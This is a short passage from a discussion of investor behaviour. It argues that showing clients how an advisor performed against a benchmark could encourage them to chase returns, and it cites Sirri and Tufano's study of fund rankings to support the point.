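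The comparisons with other investments that Tausch and colleagues proposed could also encourage people to chase returns. The American investors in Sirri and Tufano's study could already read in magazines how each fund ranked among funds of the same type, and they invested heavily in the top fifth. A client who sees that an advisor beat its benchmark by 4 points last year may find this more convincing than the return alone and move even more money, although the difference is still mostly chance.
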